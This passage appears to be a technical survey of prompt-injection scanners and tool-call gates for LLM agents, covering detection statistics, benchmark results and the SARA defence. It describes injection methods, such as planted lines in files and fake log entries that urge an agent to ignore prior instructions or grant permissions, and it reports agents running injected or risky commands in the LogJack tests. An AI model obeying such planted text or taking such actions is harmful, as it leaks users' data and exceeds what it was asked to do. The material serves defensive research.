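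Multiplying the ratios assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether the text contains an injection, the alert doesn't change how likely the call is. This assumption can easily fail. A genuine invoice may say "Send payment to our new account", which could both trigger a false alarm and lead the agent to propose an unusual payment. The gate would then count the same sentence as evidence twice.

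To avoid this, the developer should measure the call's likelihood ratio among flagged outputs only:

P(call | alert and injection) / P(call | alert and no injection).

If the suspicious call follows 2 percent of harmless flagged outputs instead of 0.2 percent, the ratio drops from 50 to 5 and the final probability drops from 29 percent to about 4 percent. The ratio would also fall if the scanner mainly caught crude injections that the agent ignores.

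### How sure the gate should be before it stops a call

The right response also depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a call serves the attacker. Stopping the call has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false stop, and allowing it has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Setting the two equal gives the threshold above which the gate should stop the call:

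*p** = cost of a false stop / (cost of a false stop + cost of a miss).

Suppose a false stop causes a loss of 1 unit. For now, we also assume that every injection caused the call in question, so we can use the probabilities above as *p*.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold *p** | Alert alone (0.8%) | Alert and suspicious call (29%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Allow | Stop |
| 100 | 1.0% | Allow | Stop |
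| 1,000 | 0.1% | Stop | Stop |

An alert alone therefore justifies stopping a call only if the call could lose more than about 122 units, so it justifies stopping one that could lose 1,000 units but not one that could lose 10. Without an alert, the probability of an injection is about 0.002 percent, which already justifies stopping a call that could lose more than about 55,000 units. The alert changes the decision only for calls that could lose between about 122 and 55,000 units.

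Sending a call for review can be better than either allowing or stopping it. After an alert, allowing the 10-unit call has an expected loss of about 0.08 units, and stopping it has one of about 0.99. If a reliable review has a loss of 0.05 units, it is the best of the three options. This supports the middle band in the scheme by Shi and colleagues, where the system asks the user to confirm. Their risk score is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects could spread. The score leaves out likelihood, so a scanner's alert would have to lower the trust rating instead.

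A request for human review only helps if someone carries out the review. In Yang's tests, one judge missed 1.4 percent of dangerous actions when a request for human review counted as a catch, but 9.8 percent when it didn't.

A system can also compare more than two or three responses. *PROVISO* (2026) describes a method that estimates how safe and useful each candidate action would be and carries out the one with the highest estimate. In the quarterly-report task, a good candidate would be emailing Alice but not the outside address.

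### How errors accumulate over a task

An agent may read many tool outputs during one task, and each gives the scanner another chance to raise a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, the probability of at least one among *n* harmless outputs is

1 − (1 − FPR)^*n*.

If a scanner has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1 percent and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 20 benign outputs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. With 100 outputs, the chance is about 63 percent. To keep it below 1 percent for a task with 20 outputs, the scanner would need an FPR of about 0.05 percent.

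Liu's data allow a rough check of the formula. The clean AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each, and PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of these outputs. The formula therefore predicts a false alarm in about 70 percent of tasks, while Liu measured 59.8 percent. For ProtectAI v2, another small scanner, the formula predicts 71 percent and Liu measured 69.1 percent. The formula can overestimate because false alarms cluster in tasks with similar outputs, and because some tasks have far fewer outputs than average. Some users avoid false alarms because of this clustering, but others may have the same task fail every time.

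The harm from false alarms depends on what an alert does. If any alert ends the task, an 18 percent chance of a false alarm means losing 18 percent of clean tasks. If an alert instead triggers a review of one later call, and the review wrongly refuses 5 percent of legitimate calls, the system loses 0.18 × 0.05, or about 0.9 percent, of clean tasks, plus the time spent on reviews.

The chance of a miss also grows with the number of injections. If an attacker plants five differently worded injections and the scanner has an independent 18 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63 percent. Five identical copies would help the attacker less, because a scanner that catches one will probably catch the others.

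### When an alert improves the gate's decisions

An alert helps the gate only where it changes a decision that the gate would otherwise get wrong. For a rule that blocks calls after an alert, the net benefit is

(harmful calls newly stopped × cost of a miss) − (legitimate calls newly stopped × cost of a false stop).

"Newly" means the gate would have allowed the call without the alert. The earlier simplification matters here because an agent doesn't follow every injection and a gate already stops some of the attacker's calls.

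In the earlier example, 100 of the million tool outputs contain injections. Assume that a side-effecting call follows each output. The scanner catches 82 injections, and the agent follows 30 percent of those, making about 25 harmful calls. The scanner also flags about 10,000 harmless outputs. If the gate normally allows every legitimate call, blocking after each alert would stop those 25 harmful calls but also about 10,000 legitimate ones.

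| Harmful calls the gate already refuses | Harmful calls newly stopped | Legitimate calls newly stopped | Legitimate calls stopped per harmful call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | About 10,000 | About 400 |
| 95% | 1.2 | About 10,000 | About 8,000 |
| All | 0 | About 10,000 | No harmful calls to stop |

The better the gate is, the fewer additional harmful calls an alert can stop, while the number of false alarms stays the same. If the gate already refuses every unauthorized call, alerts add only false alarms. Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of alerts. If the gate refuses 95 percent of harmful calls overall but does worse on those the scanner misses, as in the earlier example, the rule stops only about 0.4 additional harmful calls, or one for roughly every 24,000 legitimate calls it stops.

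Reviewing alerts greatly improves the trade-off. Suppose the gate refuses 95 percent of harmful calls, and each alert triggers a review that catches 90 percent of the remaining harmful calls while wrongly refusing 5 percent of legitimate ones. The system then stops about 450 legitimate calls for each additional harmful call it stops, instead of 8,000, but it still has to carry out about 10,000 reviews.

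A developer might also want to relax the gate when the scanner raises no alert, to reduce the gate's false alarms. This is riskier because, with the rates above, the absence of an alert lowers the odds of an injection only by a factor of about 5.5, and an attacker who gets past the scanner would then also face a weaker gate.

The argument covers only tool calls. Planted text can also distort what the agent tells the user, and a scanner that removes the text could prevent this even with a perfect gate. An alert is likely to help the gate most when the user's request is ambiguous. If the user wrote "Send the report to the people who need it", the request alone doesn't show whether the auditor's address is legitimate, and an alert on the file containing that address would be a good reason to ask the user.

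## Tests of scanners on ordinary and injected tool outputs

Most published scores for scanners come from tests on text such as chat prompts and emails, not tool outputs. In October 2026, Liu measured TPR and FPR on tool outputs for fifteen downloadable scanners and two general-purpose LLMs used as judges.

### Test data made without a model

AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. Liu ran these calls in the simulated environment, without an LLM, and recorded each output exactly as AgentDojo formats it for an agent. Because the environment contained no injected text, all 339 outputs were harmless and did not need hand labeling. The same procedure produced 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench.

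To produce injected outputs, Liu put an attack everywhere an attacker could write in the AgentDojo environment, then ran the same calls again. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from its counterpart in the clean run, and as harmless otherwise. In the quarterly-report task, the planted line would change the file's text but not a search result that listed only the identifier.

Liu had first tried to label the outputs by searching them for the attack text. This failed because AgentDojo writes its outputs in YAML and breaks long passages across lines, so the search labelled every output containing one of the main attacks as harmless. A scanner that caught those attacks would have seemed to be raising false alarms.

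Liu inserted attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, into τ-bench's product names, so the two agent tests have no authors or attack wording in common.

### False alarms and detection rates

Liu counted a task as blocked if the scanner flagged any of its harmless outputs. These are the results for six of the scanners.

| Scanner | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | TPR at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | TPR at 1% FPR, τ-bench | TPR at 1% FPR, BIPIA |
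|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta, 2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

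In each row, the first two columns of figures use the default threshold of 0.5, and the last three use whatever threshold gives an FPR of 1 percent on that benchmark. Prompt Guard 2 flags fewer than 1 percent of harmless outputs by default, so a developer who keeps the default may catch fewer injections than the table shows for the 1 percent threshold. Liu chose each 1 percent threshold using the same harmless outputs as the test, which favours the scanners.

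False-alarm rates on ordinary prose poorly predicted those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of business emails, but 30.1 percent of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9 percent of τ-bench's. Some larger products also use this scanner. For example, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) used it to run the injection check in LLM Guard, a toolkit for production applications.

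The scanners that raised the most false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to raise the most on τ-bench. The rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. A scanner's false-alarm rate could still differ greatly between benchmarks, as Prismor's did, rising from 6.5 percent on AgentDojo to 46.2 percent on τ-bench. A developer can therefore use another benchmark to rule out bad candidates, but not to predict the false-alarm rate for their own agent.

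Detection rankings transferred much less well between benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. With only fifteen scanners, the 0.28 could be due to chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out a moderate relationship. Individual reversals were large. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo, and Prismor and Sheltron swapped places between the agent benchmarks.

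PIGuard's sharp drop in performance on AgentDojo depends partly on its threshold. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1 percent of the injected outputs and flagged 20.0 percent of the harmless ones in the attacked environments. Many of those harmless outputs scored as high as the injected ones, so raising the threshold enough to remove the false alarms also removed almost all the detections.

Liu's two judges were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small models from 2024. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the Qwen judge caught 57.4 percent of AgentDojo's injections and 54.3 percent of τ-bench's, and the Llama judge caught 55.3 and 78.3 percent. Both judges did better than most of the dedicated scanners but worse than the best ones. The estimates are also imprecise. A few harmless outputs with high scores largely determined the Llama judge's threshold on AgentDojo, and the 95 percent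 interval for its detection rate there runs from 26.6 to 75.2 percent.

The judges saw the user's request, which most scanners cannot use. Sheltron can accept it, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. Including the request raised Sheltron's false-positive rate on τ-bench from 4.4 to 69.7 percent.

### The form of the training data

A November 2025 post on Mozilla.ai's blog, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, compared open scanners on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. The test's harmless examples were ordinary prompts from another dataset rather than emails and tables without attacks, so a scanner could do well partly by distinguishing prompts from documents.

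Another reason for caution is Liu's finding that PIGuard's published training data contain 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including emails and tables with attacks already inserted. None of the attack strings in Liu's BIPIA test appear in those data, so PIGuard did not simply memorize them. However, the same generator wrote the training and test attacks, and BIPIA inserts both into the same kinds of document.

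PIGuard's training data include 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in product names in τ-bench, PIGuard detected 52.1 percent of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8 percent of those containing a new one. Training on an attack's wording gave no apparent advantage when the attack appeared inside an unfamiliar database record. Only nine attacks were new to PIGuard, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit.

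Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks. Its training set draws agent-related injections from five public sources, which include documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched these sources and found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks.

This supports Liu's view that a scanner works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form. But the evidence comes mainly from two scanners, because the other developers don't publish enough data to audit. Prompt Guard 2 fits this view less well, since its model card mentions no training on agent inputs, yet it caught more than half the injections on both agent benchmarks. The audits detected only exact copies, so a scanner may have trained on paraphrases of the test attacks.

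Detection also depends on the attack's goal. On BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93 percent of injections that ask for a task unrelated to the user's. Prompt Guard 1 was next with 39 percent, and no other method exceeded 20 percent. The Qwen judge caught 61 to 69 percent of the code attacks but only 1 percent of attacks that change how the model answers the user's question, perhaps because Liu's prompt was about unrequested actions. Some of these misses are acceptable in a gate, since an injection that only makes the agent answer in code produces no tool call to authorize.

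### Why scanners flag harmless text

A scanner may have learned to react to single words, which *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls over-defence. In the paper's example, a programmer asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. ProtectAI v2 put most of its attention on the word "ignore" and labelled the question an injection.

The NotInject test set measures whether scanners mistake harmless text for an attack when it contains words common in attacks. The candidate words ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in a collection of harmless prompts. An LLM and three human reviewers pruned the list, and GPT-4o mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three of the remaining words. All four open scanners tested classified fewer than 60 percent of the sentences correctly.

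Li and Liu then trained the scanner now known as PIGuard. To build it, they trained a model in the usual way and fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token that the model flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens and added them to the training data. The finished scanner averaged over 83 percent accuracy across harmless texts, attacks and NotInject.

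Such a repair has limits. In Liu's results, PIGuard still flagged many of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar limit under controlled conditions. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data of their own scanners nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in the same style, but left most of the false alarms on security-related prompts from public collections. One scanner had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct) and still flagged about a third of those public prompts. No threshold brought any of their three scanners to an F1 of 0.95 and an FPR of 10 percent or less on the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke mistakes, and none were tool outputs, so the rates don't estimate how often scanners would err on an agent's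 tool outputs.

Newer and larger models seem less sensitive to trigger words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports no false alarms from classifiers with at least 4 billion parameters on 50 harmless queries containing words like "password" and "override", though with so few queries the true rate could still be several percent. On NotInject, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the false-positive rate of Granite, a general safety model, rose from 1.8 percent with one trigger word to 10.6 percent with three, while two other safety models had no false positives. A low false-positive rate can also mean that a model isn't very good at finding injections. Li and Liu found that Llama Guard 3 rarely misjudged the NotInject sentences but missed many attacks.

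The format of a tool output also causes false alarms. When Liu removed the YAML keys from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0 to 6.7 percent and its detection rate hardly changed. Sheltron lets the developer declare a text's source, and declaring "tool result" instead of "other" lowered its FPR from 28.6 to 10.6 percent on AgentDojo and from 85.6 to 4.4 percent on τ-bench.

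Both changes require almost no extra work, but they don't make a poor scanner good. Without the keys, PIGuard still caught only 3.0 percent of AgentDojo's injections at an FPR of 1 percent. Sheltron caught fewer of them with the correct label (20.1 percent) than with the generic one (30.3 percent).

### Commercial guardrails and injections in logs

Liu could not include closed commercial scanners, and a developer who buys one may find that it never scans the relevant text. According to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a guardrail attached to a model through that API checks prompts and model responses but not tool results, tool definitions or the arguments of tool calls. The same limits apply to its prompt-attack detection. An agent could read the quarterly report and email it to the outside address without the guardrail checking either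 the file or the call.

Developers can fill the gap themselves with code from AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, which runs a guardrail before and after each tool call and replaces a flagged result with an error message. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a separate interface that returns a score between 0 and 1 and takes no action. This suits a gate better because the developer can use the score in later decisions. Microsoft's Prompt Shields can scan tool responses and either block those it flags or annotate them as detected.

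*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether prompt-injection scanners catch injections in the logs that debugging agents read. An attacker can write to these logs without special access, since applications often copy a user's input into the error message it causes. Shah wrote 32 attacks that would fit in real logs. One reports a permission error, then cites an invented procedure number for a "resolution" that would grant broad new permissions.

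Azure's Prompt Shield flagged 1 of the 32 attacks, Google's Model Armor flagged none, and ProtectAI v2's family of classifiers flagged 1, along with a harmless log. Shah reports that all of them caught the same attacks without the surrounding log text. The timestamps and error codes evidently made the instructions look routine, which agrees with Liu's finding about form. But the sample is small, and one person wrote all the attacks.

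Outsiders can write text into a company's own logs, so exempting those logs from scanning is risky. They would still be an obvious candidate for exemption under Microsoft's suggestion that developers troubled by false positives consider exempting trusted sources.

Shah ran eight models as debugging agents on these logs in April 2026. Llama 3.3 70B ran the injected command word for word in 86.2 percent of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Telling the models only to investigate and report reduced the rate to zero for most of them, though Llama still ran the command in 30.0 percent of trials. Agents sometimes ran risky commands even after recognizing an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the injection in 115 of 160 trials but ran other risky commands of its own in 31. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from an injected command and then ran the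 rest.

### Pages from a deployed browser agent

Simulated benchmarks can't show how a scanner behaves on real traffic. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by using pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own scanner had flagged about 603,000 of them. The team added pages that matched suspicious text patterns, removed duplicates and had three recent LLMs vote on the remaining 1.09 million. Only 58,036, or 5.3 percent, contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent.

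Even if the scanner had flagged every one of those pages, only about one in ten of its alerts would have been correct. Base rates predict this kind of result. It doesn't measure the scanner's FPR, because Chen and colleagues don't report how many pages the agent read in total, and the scanner's operators may have set it to flag generously.

They then built pairs of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present and asked recent models to classify them. Most pairs used injections from live websites. A larger model doesn't remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed injections. On the HTML versions, GPT-6 Astra flagged 14.3 percent of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4.0 percent, but its published scores imply that it caught about 80 percent of the injections, compared with about 97 percent for Astra.

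A small scanner that the team trained on similar pairs did better than either, with an FPR of 1.35 percent and a detection rate of about 98 percent. These results have the same weakness as PIGuard's score on BIPIA, because the training and test pages come from one collection. The scanner also did worse on the same pages in other formats, with an FPR of 7.4 percent on the Markdown versions. Still, the results suggest that if an agent reads web pages, it is worthwhile for the developer to train a scanner on the agent's own traffic.

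### Accurate enough to block, or only to prompt a review

Developers can compare scanners at the settings they might use by the likelihood ratio of an alert, which is TPR divided by FPR. Liu's AgentDojo figures give these values.

| Scanner and setting | Injected outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs, set to 1% FPR | 82.2% | 1% | 82 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger), set to 1% FPR | 69.4% | 1% | 69 |
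| Qwen judge, default | 77.5% | 6.7% | 12 |
| Llama judge, default | 87.0% | 11.8% | 7.4 |
| PIGuard, default | 73.1% | 20.0% | 3.7 |
| ProtectAI v2, default | 58.6% | 20.0% | 2.9 |

If 1 in 1,000 tool outputs contains an injection, an output that PIGuard flags has only about a 0.4 percent chance of containing one, so the alert does little to help a gate decide whether to authorize a tool call.

Horizon-Labs and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 are the best candidates for blocking text automatically. At their default thresholds, each would have stopped at most 2.1 percent of clean tasks on either AgentDojo or τ-bench. Wolf Defender did about as well, stopping 3.1 percent of clean tasks on AgentDojo and none on τ-bench. But its developers evaluated it on AgentDojo's attacks and don't publish its training data, so its 73.8 percent detection rate on that benchmark is weaker evidence.

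Even for these scanners, the tests are too small to show that false alarms are rare enough to let the scanner block tool calls. A scanner with no false alarms in 339 outputs could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, and false alarms add up over a long task. AgentDojo's clean tasks are short, and its records are tidier than real tool outputs. A developer should therefore run the scanner on the agent's own tool outputs for a while before letting it block anything.

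The two judges are better suited to prompting a review. By default they flagged around 5 percent of τ-bench's harmless outputs, affecting 9 to 10 percent of tasks. That is too often to stop the work, but may be tolerable if an alert only adds a check before a call with side effects. Sheltron also suits this role on data like τ-bench's, provided the developer declares the source type. PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 would have triggered a review in most AgentDojo tasks, so they are hard to justify in either role for agents of that kind, although PIGuard may be useful for documents like BIPIA's.

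These figures measure the quality of the scanners' signal. They don't show whether a gate that receives the signal stops more attacks, because Liu's tests include no agent that could ignore an injection and no gate that could refuse the resulting call. A scanner might mostly catch attacks that would have failed anyway, and Shah's logs contain an example. Azure's scanner flagged only one attack, an obvious one headed "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". GPT-4o resisted that attack in all five trials without help, so blocking on Azure's alerts would have prevented none of the injected commands that GPT-4o ran. Azure's scanner missed a disguised attack whose command GPT-4o ran in all five trials.

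## The SARA experiment: alerts that trigger review of later calls

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* introduced SARA (Separating Action Induction from Runtime Authorization) in August 2026. In SARA, outside text may prompt the agent to propose a call, but it can't authorize that call. The experiment is an unusually direct test of whether an alert helps a gate, because it includes runs of the gate without the alert.

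SARA sits between the agent and the program that runs its tools. It leaves tool outputs unchanged, so in the quarterly-report task the agent reads the whole report, including the planted line. SARA works from the user's request, the tool definitions, the proposed calls and their outputs, and doesn't need access to the agent's internal reasoning.

### The contract and the probe

SARA first turns the user's request into a contract. Each item gives a type of effect, an operation, the objects or recipients it may involve and any arguments the user stated. For "find the quarterly report and send it to Alice", one item might permit the agent to disclose the quarterly report by email, with Alice as the only recipient. The contract doesn't list the tool calls in advance, because nobody knows yet which file the search will find, but nothing the agent reads later can add to the contract.

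After each tool call, an LLM called the Action Probe reads the output and the list of available tools. It works in isolation and is not told what the user wants. It judges whether the text by itself urges an action the tools could carry out, and labels the text ACTIONABLE or STATIC.

The probe does not test whether text is malicious. A checkout page that asks the visitor to log in is ACTIONABLE, and so is the planted line. An address is STATIC in a contact list but ACTIONABLE in a request to forward the report.

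The probe also records which tool the text suggests and with which arguments. Each recorded argument consists of a tool, a position and a value. For the planted line, the record would be

(send email, recipient, outside address).

If a suggestion is too vague to match a tool, the text still counts as ACTIONABLE but may leave no such record.

### From CLEAN to EXPOSED

Every session starts as CLEAN, and calls run without a full review until the first ACTIONABLE output changes the session to EXPOSED. After that, every side-effecting call in the task needs a full review. A search or read needs one only if an earlier output suggested the tool it uses and the user's request doesn't settle its arguments.

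In the example, the search runs while the session is CLEAN. Its output contains the planted line, so the session becomes EXPOSED before the agent proposes any email. SARA would still review the emails even if the agent ran ten more searches before proposing them.

This makes the gate depend on the probe. If the probe misses the planted line and nothing else triggers a review, the email to the outside address runs unchecked. The chance that the gate allows a call after a scanner miss, which is a term in the earlier formula for attack success, would then be 1. SARA would also let an agent email the whole finance department by mistake if the agent had read only clean files.

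### Support for the goal, the chain and the arguments

A call under full review runs only if it passes all three checks:

Authorized(*c*) = GoalSupport(*c*) ∧ ChainSupport(*c*) ∧ ArgumentSupport(*c*).

Goal support means the contract covers the call's operation, target and scope. Chain support means whatever the call depends on, such as a file, comes from earlier calls that served the user's task. Argument support means each argument comes from the user's request, the task history or a harmless default setting. A single unsupported argument blocks the call.

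The history contains only calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded, not plans the agent wrote down. SARA gives less weight to reads that ran without review in an EXPOSED session. Their results can supply a detail such as a file identifier, but can't establish a new recipient, amount or permission.

Applied to the two emails, the checks give these results.

| Check | Email to Alice | Email to the outside address |
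|---|---|---|
| Goal | The contract allows sending the report to Alice | The contract allows no other recipient |
| Chain | The file comes from a successful search | The file comes from a successful search |
| Recipient | The user named Alice | Only the planted line suggests the address |
| File identifier | The search result supports it | The search result supports it |
| Decision | Run | Reject |

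When SARA rejects a call, it returns the reason to the agent, and the agent can try something else. If the agent had addressed one email to both recipients, SARA should reject that email, and the agent would have to email Alice alone.

A clean report might contain the sentence "Please send comments to the finance team". The probe would label it ACTIONABLE, but the email to Alice should pass the same checks as before. It might not always pass, because SARA uses an LLM for the contract, the probing and the review, and the LLM can make mistakes at any of these steps.

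### Why repetition gives a value no authority

A legitimate search returned both the file identifier and the outside address in the same result. If the history alone could support any argument, the address would qualify for the same reason as the identifier.

SARA prevents this with a rule called No-History-Promotion. If an argument matches one that the probe recorded, only the user's request or the contract can support it. Its appearance in the history doesn't count, and it can't pass as a harmless default. The agent might later find the outside address in an old email thread, but that shows only that the address exists, not that the user wants the report sent to it. If the user had asked the agent to copy in that address, the email would pass even though the planted line also mentions it.

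The rule might let an attacker who can't steal the report stop Alice from getting it, a case the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the planted line gives the report's file identifier as well as the address. The probe might then record the identifier as a suggested attachment. The user never stated the identifier, so under a literal reading of the rule, the attachment on Alice's email would be unsupported too.

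### Results on AgentDojo

SARA's developers worded each attacker goal in four fixed ways. One tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions, one imitates a system message, one stresses how important the request is, and one is presented as advice on using a tool. This produced 3,528 attack instances on AgentDojo and 5,202 on AgentDyn. There were also 92 tasks without attacks on AgentDojo and 141 on AgentDyn.

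With GPT-4o mini as the agent on AgentDojo, SARA reduced the attack success rate from 15.79 to 0.06 percent, or from about 557 successful attacks to 2. Benign utility fell from 72.46 to 66.67 percent. Utility under attack rose from 56.01 to 63.44 percent, presumably because the agent did less work on the attacker's tasks.

A scanner alone did much worse, with an ASR of 3.94 percent and benign utility of only 44.20 percent. The paper cites ProtectAI v2 as the scanner, so a large loss of utility is to be expected, given its false alarms in Liu's tests. A scanner with fewer false alarms would be a fairer comparison, though it might stop fewer attacks. When Li and colleagues ran Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDyn with GPT-4o, benign utility didn't fall, but ASR dropped only from 37.80 to 27.15 percent. Utility under attack dropped from 55.52 to 20.80 percent, because the system discarded the whole output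 after an alert, including information that the task needed.

The experiment also included several defences that control or examine tool calls. CaMeL converts the user's request into a fixed program and restricts how data can flow through it. MELON runs the agent again with the user's task hidden and flags a call if the agent still makes it. *AttriGuard* replays each step with weakened tool outputs and rejects calls that don't recur. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives access rules from the request before the agent uses any tool. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorizes each action.

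| Defence (GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo) | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.46% | 56.01% | 15.79% |
| Scanner alone | 44.20% | 25.57% | 3.94% |
| CaMeL | 40.94% | 46.28% | 0.11% |
| MELON | 63.77% | 48.61% | 0.85% |
| AttriGuard | 59.06% | 52.92% | 0.48% |
| ClawGuard | 68.84% | 60.66% | 4.54% |
| AIRGuard | 65.58% | 49.72% | 13.32% |
| SARA | 66.67% | 63.44% | 0.06% |

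CaMeL stopped almost as many attacks as SARA but completed far fewer tasks, though the gap depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, CaMeL had a lower attack success rate than SARA (0.28 percent against 0.62 percent) but also lower benign utility (71.74 percent against 81.16 percent). With GPT-4o mini, ClawGuard kept slightly more benign utility than SARA but let through many more attacks.

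These rankings call for caution because SARA's developers tested their own system and set up its competitors. AIRGuard barely reduced ASR in their experiment, but in Qin and colleagues' own tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced ASR from 36.3 to 5.5 percent on AgentTrap, a benchmark of attacks through skills and helper files. MELON had an ASR of 25.3 percent in those tests, compared with less than 1 percent in the SARA experiment. The two papers used different models and attacks, so both sets of figures may be right, but each paper reports good results for its own system.

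ClawGuard's results differ too. Zhao and colleagues reported that no attack succeeded on any of five models in 194 AgentDojo cases. ClawGuard asks the user to approve doubtful calls, and they automatically denied every such request. SARA's developers state only that they followed each defence's official implementation. If their setup approved some of those requests, that could explain part of the gap.

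### Larger losses on dynamic tasks

On AgentDyn, where agents must change their plans as they work, SARA reduced GPT-4o mini's ASR from 16.07 to 0.17 percent. Benign utility fell by 9 percentage points, from 65.01 to 56.03 percent, compared with 6 points on AgentDojo. Three of the other models lost 12 to 13 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, which completed fewer tasks without SARA, lost about 4 and 2 points.

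| Agent on AgentDyn | Benign utility without SARA | Benign utility with SARA | ASR without SARA | ASR with SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.01% | 56.03% | 16.07% | 0.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78.96% | 67.14% | 30.91% | 0.63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.54% | 38.30% | 18.32% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.03% | 43.97% | 21.74% | 0.13% |

SARA has more chances to reject a legitimate call in dynamic tasks, and after a rejection the agent has to find another route. SARA's developers suggest that models better at planning and recovery would lose less performance.

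The true loss on dynamic tasks may be larger than these figures show, because the "AgentDyn" set in the SARA experiment probably includes all 92 AgentDojo tasks plus 49 new ones. Li and colleagues' AgentDyn benchmark has only 60 tasks, but SARA's developers count 141, and the AgentDyn code repository also supports AgentDojo's original four suites. The attack counts fit this explanation exactly. For three of the wordings, the AgentDyn set has 456 more attacks than the AgentDojo set, which matches the total for 34 Shopping or GitHub tasks with nine attacker goals each and 15 Daily Life tasks with ten each.

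CaMeL's results support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues found that it completed no AgentDyn tasks with any model they used, but in the SARA experiment it supposedly completed 25.30 percent of them with GPT-4o mini. That is about 107 completed tasks over three runs, close to the 113 it completed on AgentDojo alone.

If this reading is right, subtracting the AgentDojo results gives an estimate of SARA's results on the 49 new tasks. GPT-4o mini's benign utility on those tasks would have dropped from about 51 to 36 percent, a loss of 15 points rather than 9. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the AgentDojo tasks went equally well in both sets. The two benchmarks also wouldn't independently confirm each other, because about two thirds of the AgentDyn attacks would come from AgentDojo.

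### What the probe's record tells the gate

SARA's developers removed one part of the system at a time and repeated the tests with GPT-4o mini.

| Version of SARA | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDojo utility under attack | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.67% | 63.44% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Without the probe and its records | 67.39% | 62.05% | 3.37% | 3.02% |
| Without the argument check's veto | 69.20% | 64.54% | 2.49% | 2.73% |
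| Without No-History-Promotion | 67.75% | 64.80% | 0.65% | 0.75% |
| Without the history of successful calls | 68.12% | 53.49% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

Removing the probe raised the number of successful AgentDojo attacks from about 2 to 119. Benign utility changed by less than one percentage point on each benchmark. On AgentDojo, the difference was about 2 completed tasks in 276 runs, which could easily be due to chance.

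The version without the probe still reviewed side-effecting calls against the contract and the history. That review alone removed nearly four fifths of the attacks that succeeded against the undefended agent. Adding the probe's information removed about 98 percent of the rest. Since both versions ran the review, this further reduction came from giving the gate information about which actions and arguments outside text had suggested.

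In the quarterly-report task, the email has the right attachment and its address appears in a legitimate search result, so a reviewer without the record may conclude that the address belongs to the task. The record shows that the file contained an instruction for the agent to email that address.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the probe's effect, because the version without the probe also let all reads through without review, although their results then counted as weaker evidence. This could account for some of the difference in ASR, but probably not much, because the attacks need a side-effecting call to succeed.

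In the version without the argument check's veto, attacks could follow the task's general goal and change only a detail such as the recipient. No-History-Promotion, which uses the record most directly, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo by only about 0.6 percentage points, so the record must also help in other ways. It may make the reviewer more careful about a suggested argument even when the formal rule doesn't decide the case.

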